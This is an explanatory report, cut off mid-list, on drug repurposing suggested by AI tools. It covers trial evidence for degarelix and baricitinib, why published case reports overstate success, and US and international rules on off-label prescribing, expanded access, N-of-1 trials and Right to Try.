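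These cases are also likely to look best, since Foksinska and colleagues chose them to highlight "successful outcomes" and the tool's usefulness. Counting outcomes for every treated patient would be far more informative. The institute may already have much of that data, because it surveys participants about outcomes after the consultation.

### Suggestions that reached randomised trials

Two of mediKanren's suggestions, ketamine for ADNP syndrome and degarelix for COVID-19, had reached clinical trials by then. Degarelix got the stricter test. *Hormonal intervention for the treatment of veterans with COVID-19 requiring hospitalization (HITCH)* (Nickols, Goetz and colleagues, 2021) is the protocol for that trial, and mediKanren's Matt Might was a co-author.

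The case for degarelix was better than for most drugs doctors try in rare diseases. *Effect of Androgen Suppression on Clinical Outcomes in Hospitalized Men With COVID-19* (Nickols, Mi and colleagues, 2022) describes the earlier evidence. In mice, suppressing male hormones lowered lung levels of TMPRSS2, the protein the virus uses to enter cells. In human cells, drugs that target the hormone receptor reduced infection. Some studies of patients' records also suggested that men with suppressed hormones did better, though others did not.

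The HITCH trial randomly assigned 96 men at 14 US veterans' hospitals to standard care plus a single injection of either degarelix or a placebo. After 15 days, 19 of the 62 men on degarelix (30.6%) had died, were still in hospital or needed a ventilator, compared with 9 of the 34 men on placebo (26.5%). The investigators had intended to enrol 198 men but stopped after a planned interim analysis because the trial was unlikely to show a benefit.

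The trial was too small to rule out a moderate effect in either direction. The adjusted odds ratio for a bad outcome was 1.19 (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 3.06), so the results are compatible with degarelix halving the odds or tripling them. The men's average testosterone was also already low when they joined, perhaps because they were ill, which may have left the drug less to suppress. But a trial of enzalutamide, which blocks the hormone receptor directly, found no effect in hospitalised patients either.

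By day 15, 43 of the 62 men who took degarelix (69%) were alive and out of hospital, compared with 74% of the men on placebo. A doctor who had instead given degarelix to one man would most likely have seen him go home, and might well have credited the drug. Without a comparison group, the doctor would not have known that most men on placebo also went home.

Foksinska and colleagues responded to the HITCH result by pointing to trials of another hormone blocker, proxalutamide, in people with COVID-19 who were not in hospital. They argued that hormone suppression might still work at that earlier stage. One of the papers they cited had reported a 90% cut in men's hospitalisations, but the journal had retracted it on 10 June 2022, more than three months before their article appeared. According to the journal's notice, *Retraction* (2022), an investigation found that the methods did not adequately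 support the conclusions. An outside expert confirmed that patients were not assigned to treatment or control randomly enough, which undermines the main reason for trusting a randomised trial. The trial's researchers disagreed with the retraction.

The retraction doesn't cover another cited study, *Proxalutamide Significantly Accelerates Viral Clearance and Reduces Time to Clinical Remission* (Cadegiani, McCoy and colleagues, 2021), which reports that patients on proxalutamide cleared the virus faster. But this study shares several authors with the retracted paper, and Retraction Watch's *Researcher attacks journal for retracting his paper on COVID-19 drug* (2022) describes official investigations in Brazil into yet another of the group's proxalutamide trials, which had reported a 77% fall in deaths. It would be unwise to rely on this work until an independent group has repeated it. The proxalutamide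 papers therefore give little support to the idea behind degarelix.

Baricitinib is the best-known success. In February 2020, researchers at BenevolentAI, a London company, and their colleagues proposed this rheumatoid arthritis drug for COVID-19 in a letter to the *Lancet*. They had searched the company's knowledge graph for approved drugs that block AAK1, an enzyme that helps viruses enter cells. They also expected baricitinib to reduce inflammation, as it does in arthritis.

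Three large trials then tested it in hospitalised patients:

- ACTT-2 enrolled 1,033 people, all of whom received the antiviral remdesivir. The median time to recovery was seven days with baricitinib and eight without.
- COV-BARRIER enrolled 1,525 people and missed its main goal. The disease progressed in 27.8% of those on baricitinib and 30.5% of those on placebo, a difference that could easily be chance. But 8% died within 28 days on baricitinib, compared with 13% on placebo.
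- RECOVERY, a British trial, enrolled 8,156 people. Within 28 days, 514 of the 4,148 assigned to baricitinib (12.4%) had died, compared with 546 of the 4,008 assigned to usual care (13.6%).

The FDA approved baricitinib for some hospitalised adults with COVID-19 in 2022. The suggestion was right about the drug, but much less clearly right about AAK1. Dexamethasone, a steroid that reduces inflammation, also lowers deaths from severe COVID-19, so baricitinib's known anti-inflammatory effect may explain most of the benefit. Doctors might have tried a drug of this kind anyway, though perhaps not as early.

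The RECOVERY result corresponds to about one death prevented for every 80 people treated. No doctor could have noticed an effect of that size by watching individual patients, and the trial could detect it only because thousands of people had the same disease. Rare diseases have too few patients for a trial of that size. *AI-Driven Drug Repurposing* (Keramida, Syrigos and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, reports that COVID-19 accounted for 21.62% of AI's uses in repurposing and rare diseases for 2.63%. Baricitinib's success is encouraging, but it comes from a disease that researchers were studying intensively, and the same methods may do worse where there is less research to search.

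### Why published cases overstate success

Case reports can't be used to calculate a success rate because they don't show how many patients took a suggested drug. A doctor who tries a drug, sees no change and stops it has little reason to write a paper, and a journal has little reason to print one. Television stations don't report on children whose medicine did nothing. Suppose that 100 patients try an AI suggestion and ten improve. If doctors publish half of the ten successes and only two of the 90 failures, a reader will find five successes in seven cases, an apparent success rate of 71% when the real rate is 10%.

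The numbers in this example are invented, and nobody knows how strong the real bias is. But Coates and the surgeon both got their drugs through Fajgenbaum, and their recoveries would be much more informative if we also knew the outcomes of everyone else who followed advice from the same source.

Published successes can also overstate AI's contribution. In a 2026 newsletter, Every Cure features Jameson, a boy with Bachmann-Bupp syndrome whose development improved after he started taking DFMO, a drug for African sleeping sickness. Two doctors who study the syndrome had suggested the drug, and Every Cure is now helping them find other patients. AI deserves some of the credit for leucovorin for autism, one of the charity's early choices. Greco reports that the algorithms flagged two decades of existing research, and that a few trials had already found positive effects. Finding neglected evidence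 is useful, and some of these treatments may help many people. But a drug that has already done well in small trials is far more likely to work than one that a model has proposed from a chain of laboratory findings, so counting them together would make the model's proposals look more successful than they are.

Researchers could correct much of this by testing the suggestions in trials, including the ones that had looked successful, but such trials are hard to arrange. Chen told Greco that a trial of adalimumab for Castleman disease would cost tens of millions of dollars, while doctors would probably use the drug for fewer than 100 such patients a year in North America. Even a funded trial may enroll too few participants. *A Placebo-Controlled Exploratory Trial of Sirolimus for Tocilizumab-Resistant Idiopathic Multicentric Castleman Disease* (Koga, Sumiyoshi and colleagues, 2025) reports only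 descriptive results from two patients because the trial ended early. Fajgenbaum has taken sirolimus for more than a decade, but it is still very difficult to find out how many other patients it would help.

Every Cure could produce better figures. In February 2026 it announced that ARPA-H would give it up to $76 million more to test its most promising AI-identified candidates in laboratories and clinical trials. The results could show how often the best candidates work, if Every Cure also publishes the failures. Even then, the figure would apply to drugs that had passed a long selection process, not to the drug an AI ranks first for one patient.

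### Estimating the chance for one drug

A doctor can still roughly estimate the odds by stating the assumptions. The numbers in the following calculation are illustrative, except for the 4,000 existing medicines that the software searched for a Castleman disease treatment, a figure from Penn Medicine's *AI tool helps find life-saving medicine for rare disease* (2025).

Suppose that 8 of the 4,000 drugs would help a particular patient. A drug picked at random then has a 0.2% chance of being one of them. Suppose also that the AI is good at ranking and puts 4 of the 8 in its top 40. A drug picked from the top 40 has a chance of

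4 / 40 = 10%.

The AI has made success 50 times more likely, but nine out of ten of its top suggestions still won't help this patient.

Now suppose that a laboratory tests all 40 on the patient's cells. The test has a sensitivity of 80%, meaning that 80% of the drugs that would help pass it, and a specificity of 80%, meaning that 80% of the drugs that wouldn't help fail it. Of the 4 useful drugs, 3.2 pass on average. Of the 36 useless ones, 7.2 also pass. The chance that a drug which passes will help is therefore

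3.2 / (3.2 + 7.2) ≈ 31%.

A drug that fails the test still has a chance of about 3%, because the test misses one useful drug in five.

These results depend heavily on guesses about how many of the top 40 drugs are useful and how well the test rejects useless ones. The table varies both guesses and keeps the sensitivity at 80%.

| Useful drugs in the top 40 | Chance before the test | After passing, specificity 60% | After passing, specificity 80% | After passing, specificity 95% |
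|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 2.5% | 5% | 9% | 29% |
| 4 | 10% | 18% | 31% | 64% |
| 8 | 20% | 33% | 50% | 80% |

The top row applies to diseases that no existing drug can help. Even then, about eight of the top 40 drugs will pass the test at 80% specificity. The doctor and the family would see the same promising laboratory result as for a drug that works.

When most candidates are useless, better specificity helps much more than better sensitivity because fewer useless drugs pass the test. If four of the top 40 drugs are useful, and the test has 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity, a drug that passes has a 31% chance of being useful. Raising the specificity to 95% increases that chance to 64%, while raising the sensitivity to 95% instead increases it only to about 35%.

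In Jorie Kraus's case, the repeated tests on her skin cells make a simple measurement error unlikely. But the specificity in this calculation is about how well the test rules out drugs that won't help the patient, and nobody knows that for the skin-cell test. A drug that reliably raises WAC in skin cells would pass every time, even if it didn't raise WAC in her brain or raised it too late to change her development. Repeating the test therefore can't raise the odds the way a second, independent kind of evidence could, such as the same effect in nerve cells grown from her own cells.

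## What do off-label prescribing rules require?

In the United States, doctors can prescribe a drug off-label without estimating how likely it is to help. Some other countries set conditions, though doctors and hospitals do not always meet them. Insurers ask for evidence, but mostly when a drug is expensive.

### Why US doctors don't need the FDA's permission

Congress gave the FDA power over the companies that sell drugs. A company must show that its drug is safe and effective for each use on the label, the approved text that tells doctors what the drug is for and how to give it. States license and discipline doctors. Once a drug is on the market for one use, federal law generally leaves other uses to the doctor's judgement. There are a few exceptions. For example, distributing human growth hormone for unauthorised uses is a federal crime.

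Drug makers have much less freedom than doctors. Federal law requires a drug's label to give adequate directions for its intended uses. If a company promotes a new use, prosecutors can argue that the company intends that use and that the label lacks directions for it, which would make the sale illegal. In 2004 Warner-Lambert, a subsidiary of Pfizer, pleaded guilty and agreed to pay $430 million for promoting the seizure medicine gabapentin for unapproved uses, including bipolar disorder. Companies may still share some scientific findings with doctors, and US courts have not settled how far free speech rights protect truthful promotion.

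The limit on promotion gives a company a reason to run trials if it wants to advertise a new use. It does little to restrain AI suggestions, because groups such as the Mayo team and Every Cure don't sell the drugs they suggest.

Federal law sets no minimum standard of evidence for an off-label prescription, and nobody has to review the prescription first. Mayo's ethics committees and lawyers looked at the plan for Jorie Kraus, but a doctor working alone could have prescribed her clonazepam without waiting for a review, and would have had no duty to report whether it helped. Fear of a lawsuit or a disciplinary hearing discourages some reckless prescribing, but either would happen only after the drug had been prescribed.

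The American Medical Association's ethical guidance goes further. It tells doctors who prescribe off-label to examine the evidence critically, consult knowledgeable colleagues, obtain explicit consent, stop a drug that isn't helping, and share their results, including bad ones, with other doctors. Few seem to share their results. The FDA and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) run a free website called CURE ID, where doctors and patients can report how an off-label treatment went. By August 2026 it had about 1,500 such reports, according to *Drug Repurposing* (2026), a set of slides the Reagan-Udall Foundation published after a public meeting it held with the FDA. Another 115,000 cases came from electronic health records, so nobody had to report them.

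### How much off-label use has evidence behind it?

*Off-label Prescribing Among Office-Based Physicians* (2006) provides the best-known estimate of off-label use. Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford used a 2001 survey in which US doctors recorded each drug they used to treat patients and the diagnosis it was for. For 160 common drugs, 21% of use was off-label, or about 150 million drug mentions in one year. The share was 46% for seizure medicines and 83% for gabapentin. They also looked up each use in DRUGDEX, a reference work that grades the evidence for drugs, and found that 73% of the off-label use had little or no scientific support. About 15% of all use of these drugs was both off-label and poorly supported.

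These data are now 25 years old, but Liang and Cai (2025) still use the 21% figure in *Off-label drug use in China after the Physician Law (2021)*. The more recent Chinese surveys they review suggest that a single national figure isn't very informative. In those that weren't limited to one drug, the off-label share ranged from 2.25% to 85.55%, depending on the hospital and department. Shares for children are usually at the high end. Liang and Cai cite estimates of 53.0–82.7% for Chinese children treated as outpatients and 55–80% for prescriptions to newborns in France.

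*Association of Off-label Drug Use and Adverse Drug Events in an Adult Population* (Eguale et al., 2016) examined whether poorly supported off-label prescribing harms patients. It followed 46,021 adults in Quebec who started 151,305 prescriptions between 2005 and 2009. Their doctors recorded electronically why they prescribed each drug and, if they stopped it, why. These records showed which uses were off-label and which drugs the doctors had stopped because of an adverse event.

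Adverse events occurred at a rate of 12.5 per 10,000 person-months with on-label use and 21.7 with off-label use that lacked strong evidence (a person-month is one person taking a drug for one month). After adjustment for differences between the patients, the rate for off-label use without strong evidence was 54% higher than for on-label use (95% confidence interval 37% to 72%). The rate for off-label use with strong evidence was 10% higher than for on-label use, a difference that could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval 12% lower to 38% higher).

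The unadjusted gap is 9.2 events per 10,000 person-months, or about one extra adverse event for every 90 years of treatment, a modest risk for a patient with a good chance of benefiting. The study was observational, so some of the gap may exist because doctors try unsupported drugs on patients who are harder to treat. It also missed any harm that a doctor didn't notice or didn't attribute to the drug, and it included no children. Still, it suggests that safety depends more on the strength of the evidence than on whether the use is on the label. An AI suggestion that nobody has tested in patients belongs with the uses that had the higher rate of adverse events.

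### Countries that set conditions

Doctors in the United Kingdom can also prescribe off-label without asking the medicines regulator. But the General Medical Council, which registers doctors and can strike them off, sets conditions in *Good practice in prescribing and managing medicines and devices* (2021). The same conditions apply to medicines with no UK licence. The doctor must be satisfied that there is enough evidence or experience of using the medicine to show it is safe and effective. The doctor must also take responsibility for monitoring the patient, or arrange for another doctor to do so, and record the reasons for any prescription that departs from common practice.

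These conditions would apply to a doctor treating Rob Galloway's daughter in Brighton. Decades of experience with clonazepam would help show that it was reasonably safe for her. The only evidence of its effect on her syndrome would be Jorie's case and some laboratory results. The guidance doesn't say how much evidence is enough, so two careful doctors could reach different conclusions.

Italy sets an explicit minimum of evidence for off-label prescribing. A 1998 law allows a doctor to prescribe off-label for an individual patient when approved medicines would not be useful, provided that the patient consents and internationally recognised scientific publications support the use. The 2008 budget law added a requirement for favourable results from at least a phase 2 trial. Such trials usually involve dozens to a few hundred patients and give the first good indication of whether a drug works.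 Read literally, this requirement excludes nearly every AI suggestion for an ultra-rare disease. It protects patients from poorly supported treatments, but it can also leave them without a treatment to try when no trial is likely to happen.

China's Physician Law of 2021 allows off-label prescribing when no effective or better treatment exists, evidence-based medicine supports the use, and the patient consents. Hospitals must also have a system for reviewing prescriptions. Liang and Cai found 46 relevant court judgments from 2014 to 2024. The courts held the hospital liable in 41 of them, including all five cases that arose after the law passed. The reason was poor evidence in 15 cases, a failure of consent in 11 and a failure of internal review in 3. The other 12 judgments didn't specify. (Patients who do well rarely sue, so these figures can't show how often off-label prescribing gets a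 hospital into trouble.)

Chinese courts accept a narrower range of evidence than Chinese doctors do. A hospital may rely on a foreign drug label, an international guideline or a trial in a leading journal. Courts often ask an appraisal institution whether the evidence was sufficient, and these institutions look mainly in authoritative Chinese textbooks and guidelines. Liang and Cai found no appraisal that relied on foreign literature or an expert's personal opinion. In one case, the doctors had followed a guideline on inducing labour published in a journal. The appraisers gave it little weight and said the doctors should have relied on a manual organised by the Ministry of Health. A doctor can therefore follow good international evidence and still lose in court. Courts would be very unlikely to accept an AI suggestion for a disease with a hundred known patients, because textbooks probably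 won't mention the treatment.

Many Chinese hospitals also fall short of the law. In one survey of 415 hospitals, 63% required consent for off-label use and 48% had an internal review procedure. Liang and Cai found no sign that courts or hospitals considered whether a better treatment existed, although this is one of the law's conditions. Practice may be improving. In one hospital's obstetrics department, the share of inpatient off-label prescriptions without sufficient evidence fell from 30% in the first half of 2021 to 9% in the first half of 2022. A comparison of two periods in one department can't establish that the law caused the fall.

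The most useful idea from China may be the catalogue that many hospitals keep of off-label uses they have already assessed. A doctor can prescribe a listed use after a quick check by two departments, but an unlisted use must also go to the hospital's drug, quality and ethics committees. This lets the hospital focus on unfamiliar uses, which would include almost any new AI suggestion, without delaying routine off-label prescribing much.

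### Payment as a hidden evidence standard

In the United States, an insurer may be the first to ask for evidence. Medicare, the public programme mainly for people over 65, can pay for a drug under its outpatient prescription plans only if the use is "medically accepted". The FDA must have approved the use, or it must be supported by one of two reference works, known as compendia: AHFS Drug Information or DRUGDEX. Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes, uses the same two compendia to define the uses that states are generally expected to cover. For cancer drugs, Medicare also accepts several other compendia, including one from the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, and sometimes journal articles.

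Private insurers write their own rules. Susan Cantrell heads a professional association whose members mostly work for organisations that pay for drugs. She said at the August meeting that insurers may refuse to pay for a use on the label and may pay for one that isn't on it (Reagan-Udall Foundation, *Drug Repurposing*, transcript, 2026). Some drugs are the standard treatment for a disease that their labels don't mention.

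A drug that an AI system has just proposed for one patient won't be in any compendium for that use, so a Medicare prescription plan can't cover it, however ill the patient is and however good the doctor's reasoning. A private insurer has more discretion, and the doctor can send it the relevant papers and appeal if it refuses. Snow and Richardson (2026), both lawyers, suggest in *Old Drugs, New Tricks* that insurance coverage is the most obvious barrier to off-label treatment.

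Compendia are also an unreliable test of evidence. Sundeep Agrawal, who works at the FDA on updating the labels of old cancer drugs, warned at the meeting that compendia can be unclear about how they assess evidence, may cite little current evidence and often have no systematic way of updating their entries. The FDA consults them to decide which uses to examine, then reviews the original studies itself. An insurer that relies on the listing alone may pay for a use with weak evidence and refuse one with better evidence that is not yet listed.

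The insurer's check matters mostly for expensive drugs. Most families could afford clonazepam without insurance, but many patients could not afford adalimumab, which the surgeon with Castleman disease took. Price is a poor guide to a drug's dangers, so a cheap drug with serious side effects can reach a patient without anyone asking for evidence, while an insurer may block a safer drug because it costs more.

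In some places, the label affects whether patients can get a drug at all, as well as whether it is paid for. Emily Einstein of the American Society of Addiction Medicine told the meeting that experts who work in prisons and jails say off-label drugs are not allowed there. Approving a drug for a new use can therefore help patients there, even when doctors elsewhere already prescribe it for that use.

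### The FDA's 2026 request for repurposing candidates

The FDA's *Drug Repurposing for Unmet Medical Needs; Request for Information* (2026) asked the public in May to suggest new uses for existing drugs. The agency was looking for approved drugs in which companies appeared to have no commercial interest, and it set three criteria for a new use:

- compelling scientific evidence that the drug is effective for the new use
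- the same dosage form and route of administration as for an approved use
- a comparable safety profile in the patients who would take it for the new use and those who already take it

The FDA also invited promising candidates that didn't yet meet all three, and divided suggestions into three scenarios. Scenario 1 covers drugs that may already have enough evidence for approval. Scenario 2 covers drugs with encouraging case reports or small studies in patients. Scenario 3 covers drugs with only laboratory or computer evidence, and the FDA names AI as one source of such drugs.

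Clonazepam for Jorie's syndrome would have started in scenario 3, but the case report of her treatment moved it to scenario 2. The drug probably meets the dosage form criterion, and there is a reasonable argument that it meets the safety criterion because children with seizures already take it. It clearly doesn't meet the first criterion, since the clinical evidence is mainly one child's open-label treatment.

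The FDA received 608 comments. After it removed near-duplicates, 547 remained, covering 132 drug-disease pairs. About 40% of the 547 mentioned ketamine, partly because the company Ember Health had urged patients and doctors to write in. Another quarter mentioned long COVID. Rare diseases came up in 93 comments, which named 82 different diseases, and two of those comments concerned DeSanto-Shinawi syndrome. Caroline Huang, who presented these preliminary figures for the FDA, said that the number of comments would not determine whether a candidate had enough evidence. This helps rare diseases, since each draws few comments.

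Many of the organisations that replied wanted help producing evidence. Al-Faruque (2026), in *Drug repurposing*, reports that the Duke-Margolis Center for Health Policy described nonprofits, patient groups and universities as the most active in repurposing generic drugs, even though the approval system is designed for companies. NORD, a US organisation for people with rare diseases, pointed out that patients may already be taking a drug off-label, which can make it nearly impossible to recruit them for a trial to find out whether it works.

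The National Health Council, which represents patient organisations, was particularly concerned about AI suggestions and urged the FDA to treat them as hypotheses until there is clinical evidence. It also warned that patients with few options might read too much into a public list of candidates. This worry is reasonable, because a family that sees a drug on an FDA list may not notice that it is there only because a model scored it highly.

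FDA officials say they won't lower the standard for approval. Marta Sokolowska, who leads much of the work, told the August meeting that the aim was "not simply to encourage off-label use or circulate promising observations". A new use still needs "substantial evidence" of effectiveness, which normally means at least one well-controlled study plus confirming evidence. The FDA can be flexible about what counts. It recently approved leucovorin for a rare genetic disorder that keeps folate, a B vitamin, from reaching the brain. It based the approval on a review of published work, including case reports with details of individual patients, and on knowledge of how the drug acts. In the Reagan-Udall Foundation's *Drug Repurposing Afternoon Transcript* (2026), Emily Freilich of the FDA said that a very large effect that would not be expected in the natural course of the disease can sometimes be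 enough by itself. Jorie's case is harder to judge this way because most children with her syndrome eventually learn to walk.

By the time of the meeting, the FDA had also begun using the MODERN Labeling Act, a 2020 law that lets it require new labels for certain generic drugs whose original brand has left the market. It made the first such change in June 2026 and a second soon afterwards. The agency has a research agreement with Every Cure to look for generic drugs that might treat rare diseases, and it plans to publish a framework for choosing candidates. Christine Colvis of the NIH said her agency was close to announcing a prize for people who assemble evidence on promising generic drugs.

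Janet Woodcock, a former acting head of the FDA, doubted that new labels would change much. She said doctors don't consult the labels of old generic drugs, and generic manufacturers don't want new uses added because these bring extra duties, such as monitoring safety. She suggested that the FDA instead publish a finding that a use is safe and effective, which patients could show to their insurers. This would be quicker than negotiating with ten manufacturers of the same drug, but someone would still have to produce the evidence.

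### What ordinary off-label use can and can't justify

Off-label prescribing works best for drugs like methotrexate. According to a blog post by the law firm Reed Smith, methotrexate has been a recognised first treatment for juvenile dermatomyositis for over 20 years. This autoimmune disease affects about three children in a million and can disable them. The label still doesn't include this use, but a doctor prescribing it can look up the dose, read how other children did and ask a colleague what tends to go wrong.

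A doctor with a new AI suggestion has the same legal right to prescribe but very little of this knowledge. Before Jorie's first dose, nobody knew what dose would raise WAC in a child's brain or how long that would take. Clonazepam relaxes muscles and causes drowsiness, and children with her syndrome often have low muscle tone already, so the drug's record in other children might not have predicted how she would tolerate it. The American Medical Association tells doctors to disclose how much experience the profession has with an innovative use, and the profession apparently had none with clonazepam in this syndrome.

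Experience with one patient may not help doctors treat the next one either. Matt Hall of the NIH told the August meeting about a screen of approved drugs on cells from patients with Sanfilippo syndrome, a rare inherited disease. The screen found three promising drugs for one patient. A physician prescribed one of them, and Hall said it was helping. But the same drug didn't work on cells from other patients with the same disease. Doctors learn from off-label use when their patients are similar enough for one result to inform the next, so that knowledge may never build up for a drug that suits only one patient's cells.

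Sometimes a few cases are enough to support recommending a drug. *Balamuthia*, an amoeba that infects the brain, used to kill about 95% of patients. In 2018 researchers reported that nitroxoline, an old European antibiotic, killed the amoeba in the laboratory. A dying man in San Francisco recovered after taking it, and so did a little girl. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention waited for the second case before recommending the drug, and Heather Stone of the FDA estimates that about half of patients now survive. Nitroxoline isn't approved in the United States, so both doctors needed the FDA's permission to use it. The girl's mother, not her doctor, reported the recovery to CURE ID, and for several years her report was the only public record of the case.

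## What does expanded access require, and when does it apply?

Doctors usually get permission to use an unapproved drug such as nitroxoline through expanded access, which lets a seriously ill patient get an investigational drug outside a trial. For this purpose, a drug that the FDA hasn't approved counts as investigational even if doctors in other countries have prescribed it for decades.

### Requesting a drug for one patient

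The treating physician makes the request, first asking the company that makes the drug for a letter of authorization. As FDA's *For Physicians* explains, this letter lets the agency consult the data the company has already filed. Without it, the physician must send the FDA enough information to establish the drug's quality. The FDA can't make a company supply the drug, and the company may have little to spare or may fear that a death will complicate its application for approval. It also has little to gain from supplying a drug it is developing for one disease to a patient with an unrelated one, which an AI suggestion would often require.

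The physician then sends the FDA a short form with the patient's history and the treatment plan. Slides from the Reagan-Udall Foundation (2026) list four criteria for every kind of expanded access:

- The patient has a serious or immediately life-threatening disease.
- No comparable or satisfactory alternative treatment exists.
- The potential benefit justifies the potential risks.
- Supplying the drug won't interfere with the trials needed to develop it.

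For a single patient, the regulation as published by FindLaw adds two requirements. The physician must judge that the drug's probable risk is no greater than that of the disease, and the FDA must find that the patient can't get the drug through an existing trial or programme.

Expanded access can apply to a patient with a serious disease, even if the patient isn't dying. eCFR's *Investigational New Drug Application*, the government's online text of the rules, counts a disease as serious if it has a substantial and lasting effect on daily life. Jorie Kraus's syndrome would probably have qualified as serious.

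An ethics committee must approve the treatment before the first dose. This normally requires a full meeting, but the physician can use the application form to request approval from the chair or one designated member instead. The patient or a legal representative must also sign a consent form. Clinical Leader (2025) reports that the FDA's updated guidance includes a template for this consent form, which should help doctors making their first request. Treatment can begin 30 days after the FDA receives the application, or sooner if the agency agrees.

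After treatment begins, the physician must tell the FDA within seven calendar days about any unexpected reaction that is fatal or life-threatening and that the drug may have caused. The limit for other serious and unexpected reactions is 15 days. Treatment that lasts longer than a year requires annual reports. When treatment ends, the physician sends the FDA and the company a summary of the results, including minor side effects, according to the Reagan-Udall Foundation's *Reporting Requirements for Single-Patient EA*. The FDA normally allows only one course of treatment of a set length, so a child who might need a drug for decades would need express permission for long-term use.

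Expanded access has a faster process for emergencies, which AGG's *Let It Grow* describes as cases where treatment must happen within hours. The physician can get permission by telephone and send the paperwork within 15 working days. The ethics committee doesn't have to approve the treatment first, but the physician must notify it within five working days. The consent rules still apply.

The FDA rarely refuses expanded access requests. RAPS's *FDA Approved Nearly All Expanded Access Requests* reports that in the 2016 fiscal year the agency's drug centre approved 99.4% of 1,554 requests and its biologics centre approved 96.6% of 203. FDA's *CBER Expanded Access Submission Receipt Reports* shows a lower rate for non-emergency, single-patient applications for biologics, which include gene and cell therapies. The centre let 173 of 192 of these proceed (90%), compared with all 136 emergency applications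 for single patients.

These rates leave out patients whose requests the company refused, because their doctors then had little reason to apply. Scott Gottlieb, then the FDA's commissioner, told Congress in 2017 that the agency recommended meaningful changes, such as a different dose or closer monitoring, in about 10% of cases, so the rates don't show that FDA review is a formality. The published counts cover applications and permissions, so they can't show how often the drugs helped.

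### Which AI suggestions need permission?

Most AI suggestions don't need expanded access, because developers usually search only approved drugs, as the Mayo team did. If a pharmacy can supply the drug normally, a doctor can prescribe it off-label without asking the FDA. Expanded access is necessary when the AI suggests a drug that is still in trials or one that only foreign regulators have approved.

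A few approved drugs also fall under these rules. The FDA restricts the supply of some dangerous drugs through special safety programmes, and a patient who doesn't meet a programme's conditions may need expanded access to get the drug. Citeline's *When Expanded Access Also Means Off-Label Use* reports that the agency has received such requests for off-label uses and handled them case by case. A doctor therefore needs to check both whether the FDA has approved a drug and whether it restricts the drug's supply.

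### When does a trial in one patient need the FDA?

A doctor who wants to find out whether an approved drug works may decide to run an N-of-1 trial, in which the patient takes the drug in some periods and a comparator, often a placebo, in others. Federal rules treat such an experiment as a clinical investigation, which normally requires an investigational new drug application (IND). But the eCFR text exempts a trial of a drug already lawfully on the US market if it meets all of these conditions:

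- Nobody intends to submit the trial to the FDA as a well-controlled study supporting a new use or another significant change to the label.
- Nobody intends to use it to support a significant change in advertising for a prescription drug.
- The dose, route, type of patient and other features don't significantly increase the drug's risks or make them less acceptable.
- The trial follows the rules on ethics review and informed consent.
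- The investigator doesn't promote the drug as safe or effective for the use under study, and follows the rules on charging for it.

Using a placebo doesn't in itself create a need for an IND.

A trial of clonazepam in one child with Jorie's syndrome could well be exempt. Risk is the hardest condition to judge. A dose that doctors give to toddlers with seizures would raise fewer concerns than one several times higher. But even at the usual dose, side effects such as drowsiness may be less acceptable in a child who has no seizures to treat. The investigator makes the first judgement and can ask the FDA if unsure.

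The labeling condition depends on the investigator's intent. A doctor can run an exempt trial to decide one child's treatment and publish the result. But if the doctor plans to submit the trial to the FDA as evidence for a new use, it needs an IND. This complicates the FDA's effort to find new uses for old drugs, because the trials most useful for changing a label require the most paperwork.

*A Useful and Sustainable Role for N-of-1 Trials in the Healthcare Ecosystem* (Selker, Cohen and colleagues, 2022) also uses "N-of-1" for tests of a treatment designed for one patient with a rare disease. A newly made treatment isn't yet on the market, so the exemption can't cover it.

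The rules can discourage doctors from checking whether a drug works. A doctor who gives clonazepam openly and watches what happens is usually practising ordinary medicine and needs no ethics review. If the doctor adds blinded placebo periods in random order, the same treatment becomes an experiment that an ethics committee must approve, although the child may take less of the drug and the family will learn more. (Where care ends and research begins is sometimes disputed.)

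### Right to Try and the WHO framework

The federal Right to Try Act of 2018 lets some patients receive unapproved drugs without permission from the FDA or an ethics committee. More than 30 states had already passed similar laws. Under the federal law, the patient must have a life-threatening disease, have exhausted approved treatments, be unable to join a trial of the drug, and give written consent. The company must also agree to supply the drug. Each year the company sends the FDA a summary of the doses supplied, the patients treated, the uses and any known serious adverse events, but no one has to report whether the patients got better.

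The Right to Try Act is of almost no use for drug repurposing, because it covers only drugs that the FDA hasn't approved for any use. The drug must also have completed a phase 1 trial, usually a small first test of safety, and still be in active development. Clonazepam doesn't qualify because it is already approved, and an old foreign drug wouldn't qualify if no company is developing it in the United States. Even for new drugs, the Act only removes the need for FDA permission, which the agency rarely refused. Companies can still refuse Right to Try requests, just as they can refuse expanded access requests.

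The World Health Organization developed a framework for monitored emergency use of unproven interventions (MEURI) after the 2014 Ebola outbreak in West Africa, when doctors had experimental treatments but no proven ones. The framework, updated in 2022, says doctors may use an unproven treatment outside a trial if no proven treatment exists, a trial can't start immediately, and laboratory or animal data give some support. Qualified scientists must judge the balance of risk and benefit favourable, the national authorities and an ethics committee must approve, and patients must consent. Doctors must monitor patients, record the results and share them promptly with other doctors and researchers. The treatment must not delay a proper trial.

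The framework is guidance for public health emergencies, so it doesn't govern the treatment of a child with a rare genetic disease. But its requirement to share results would suit treatments suggested by AI well. For a syndrome as rare as Jorie's, good records from ten treated patients would cover about a tenth of the known patients.

| Route | Permission from a regulator | Ethics review | Required reports |
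|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary off-label prescription in the US | No | No | None to the FDA on whether the drug worked |
| Single-patient expanded access | Yes | Yes, but afterwards in an emergency | Serious reactions, annual reports and a final summary |
| Right to Try | No | No | The company's annual summary to the FDA |
| WHO framework | Yes, from national authorities | Yes | Results shared promptly with doctors and researchers |

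### Treatments made for one mutation

Expanded access lets a patient receive a drug but doesn't let a company sell it. This matters for treatments made for one patient or a few, because insurers typically don't pay for investigational products and each case needs another source of funding. In February 2026 the FDA published draft guidance on how developers of such treatments could win approval without a randomised trial, an approach it calls the plausible mechanism framework.

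Much of the thinking behind the FDA's plausible mechanism pathway comes from the case of a baby known as KJ, who had a urea cycle disorder, an inherited disease in which ammonia builds up in the blood. In PRIM&R's *The Promise and Perils of FDA's New 'Plausible Mechanism' Pathway*, the bioethicist Holly Fernandez Lynch explains that doctors at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia treated KJ with a gene editor under single-patient expanded access. The team could reuse the main editing machinery and the fatty particles that carry it into cells. Only the guide RNA, which directs the editor to the mutation, was specific to KJ. If every new guide counted as a new drug, developers would have to repeat most of the work for each child.

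Fernandez Lynch lists five things that the FDA took from the case:

- a clear molecular cause of the disease
- a treatment aimed at that cause
- a known natural history, meaning the course the disease takes without the treatment
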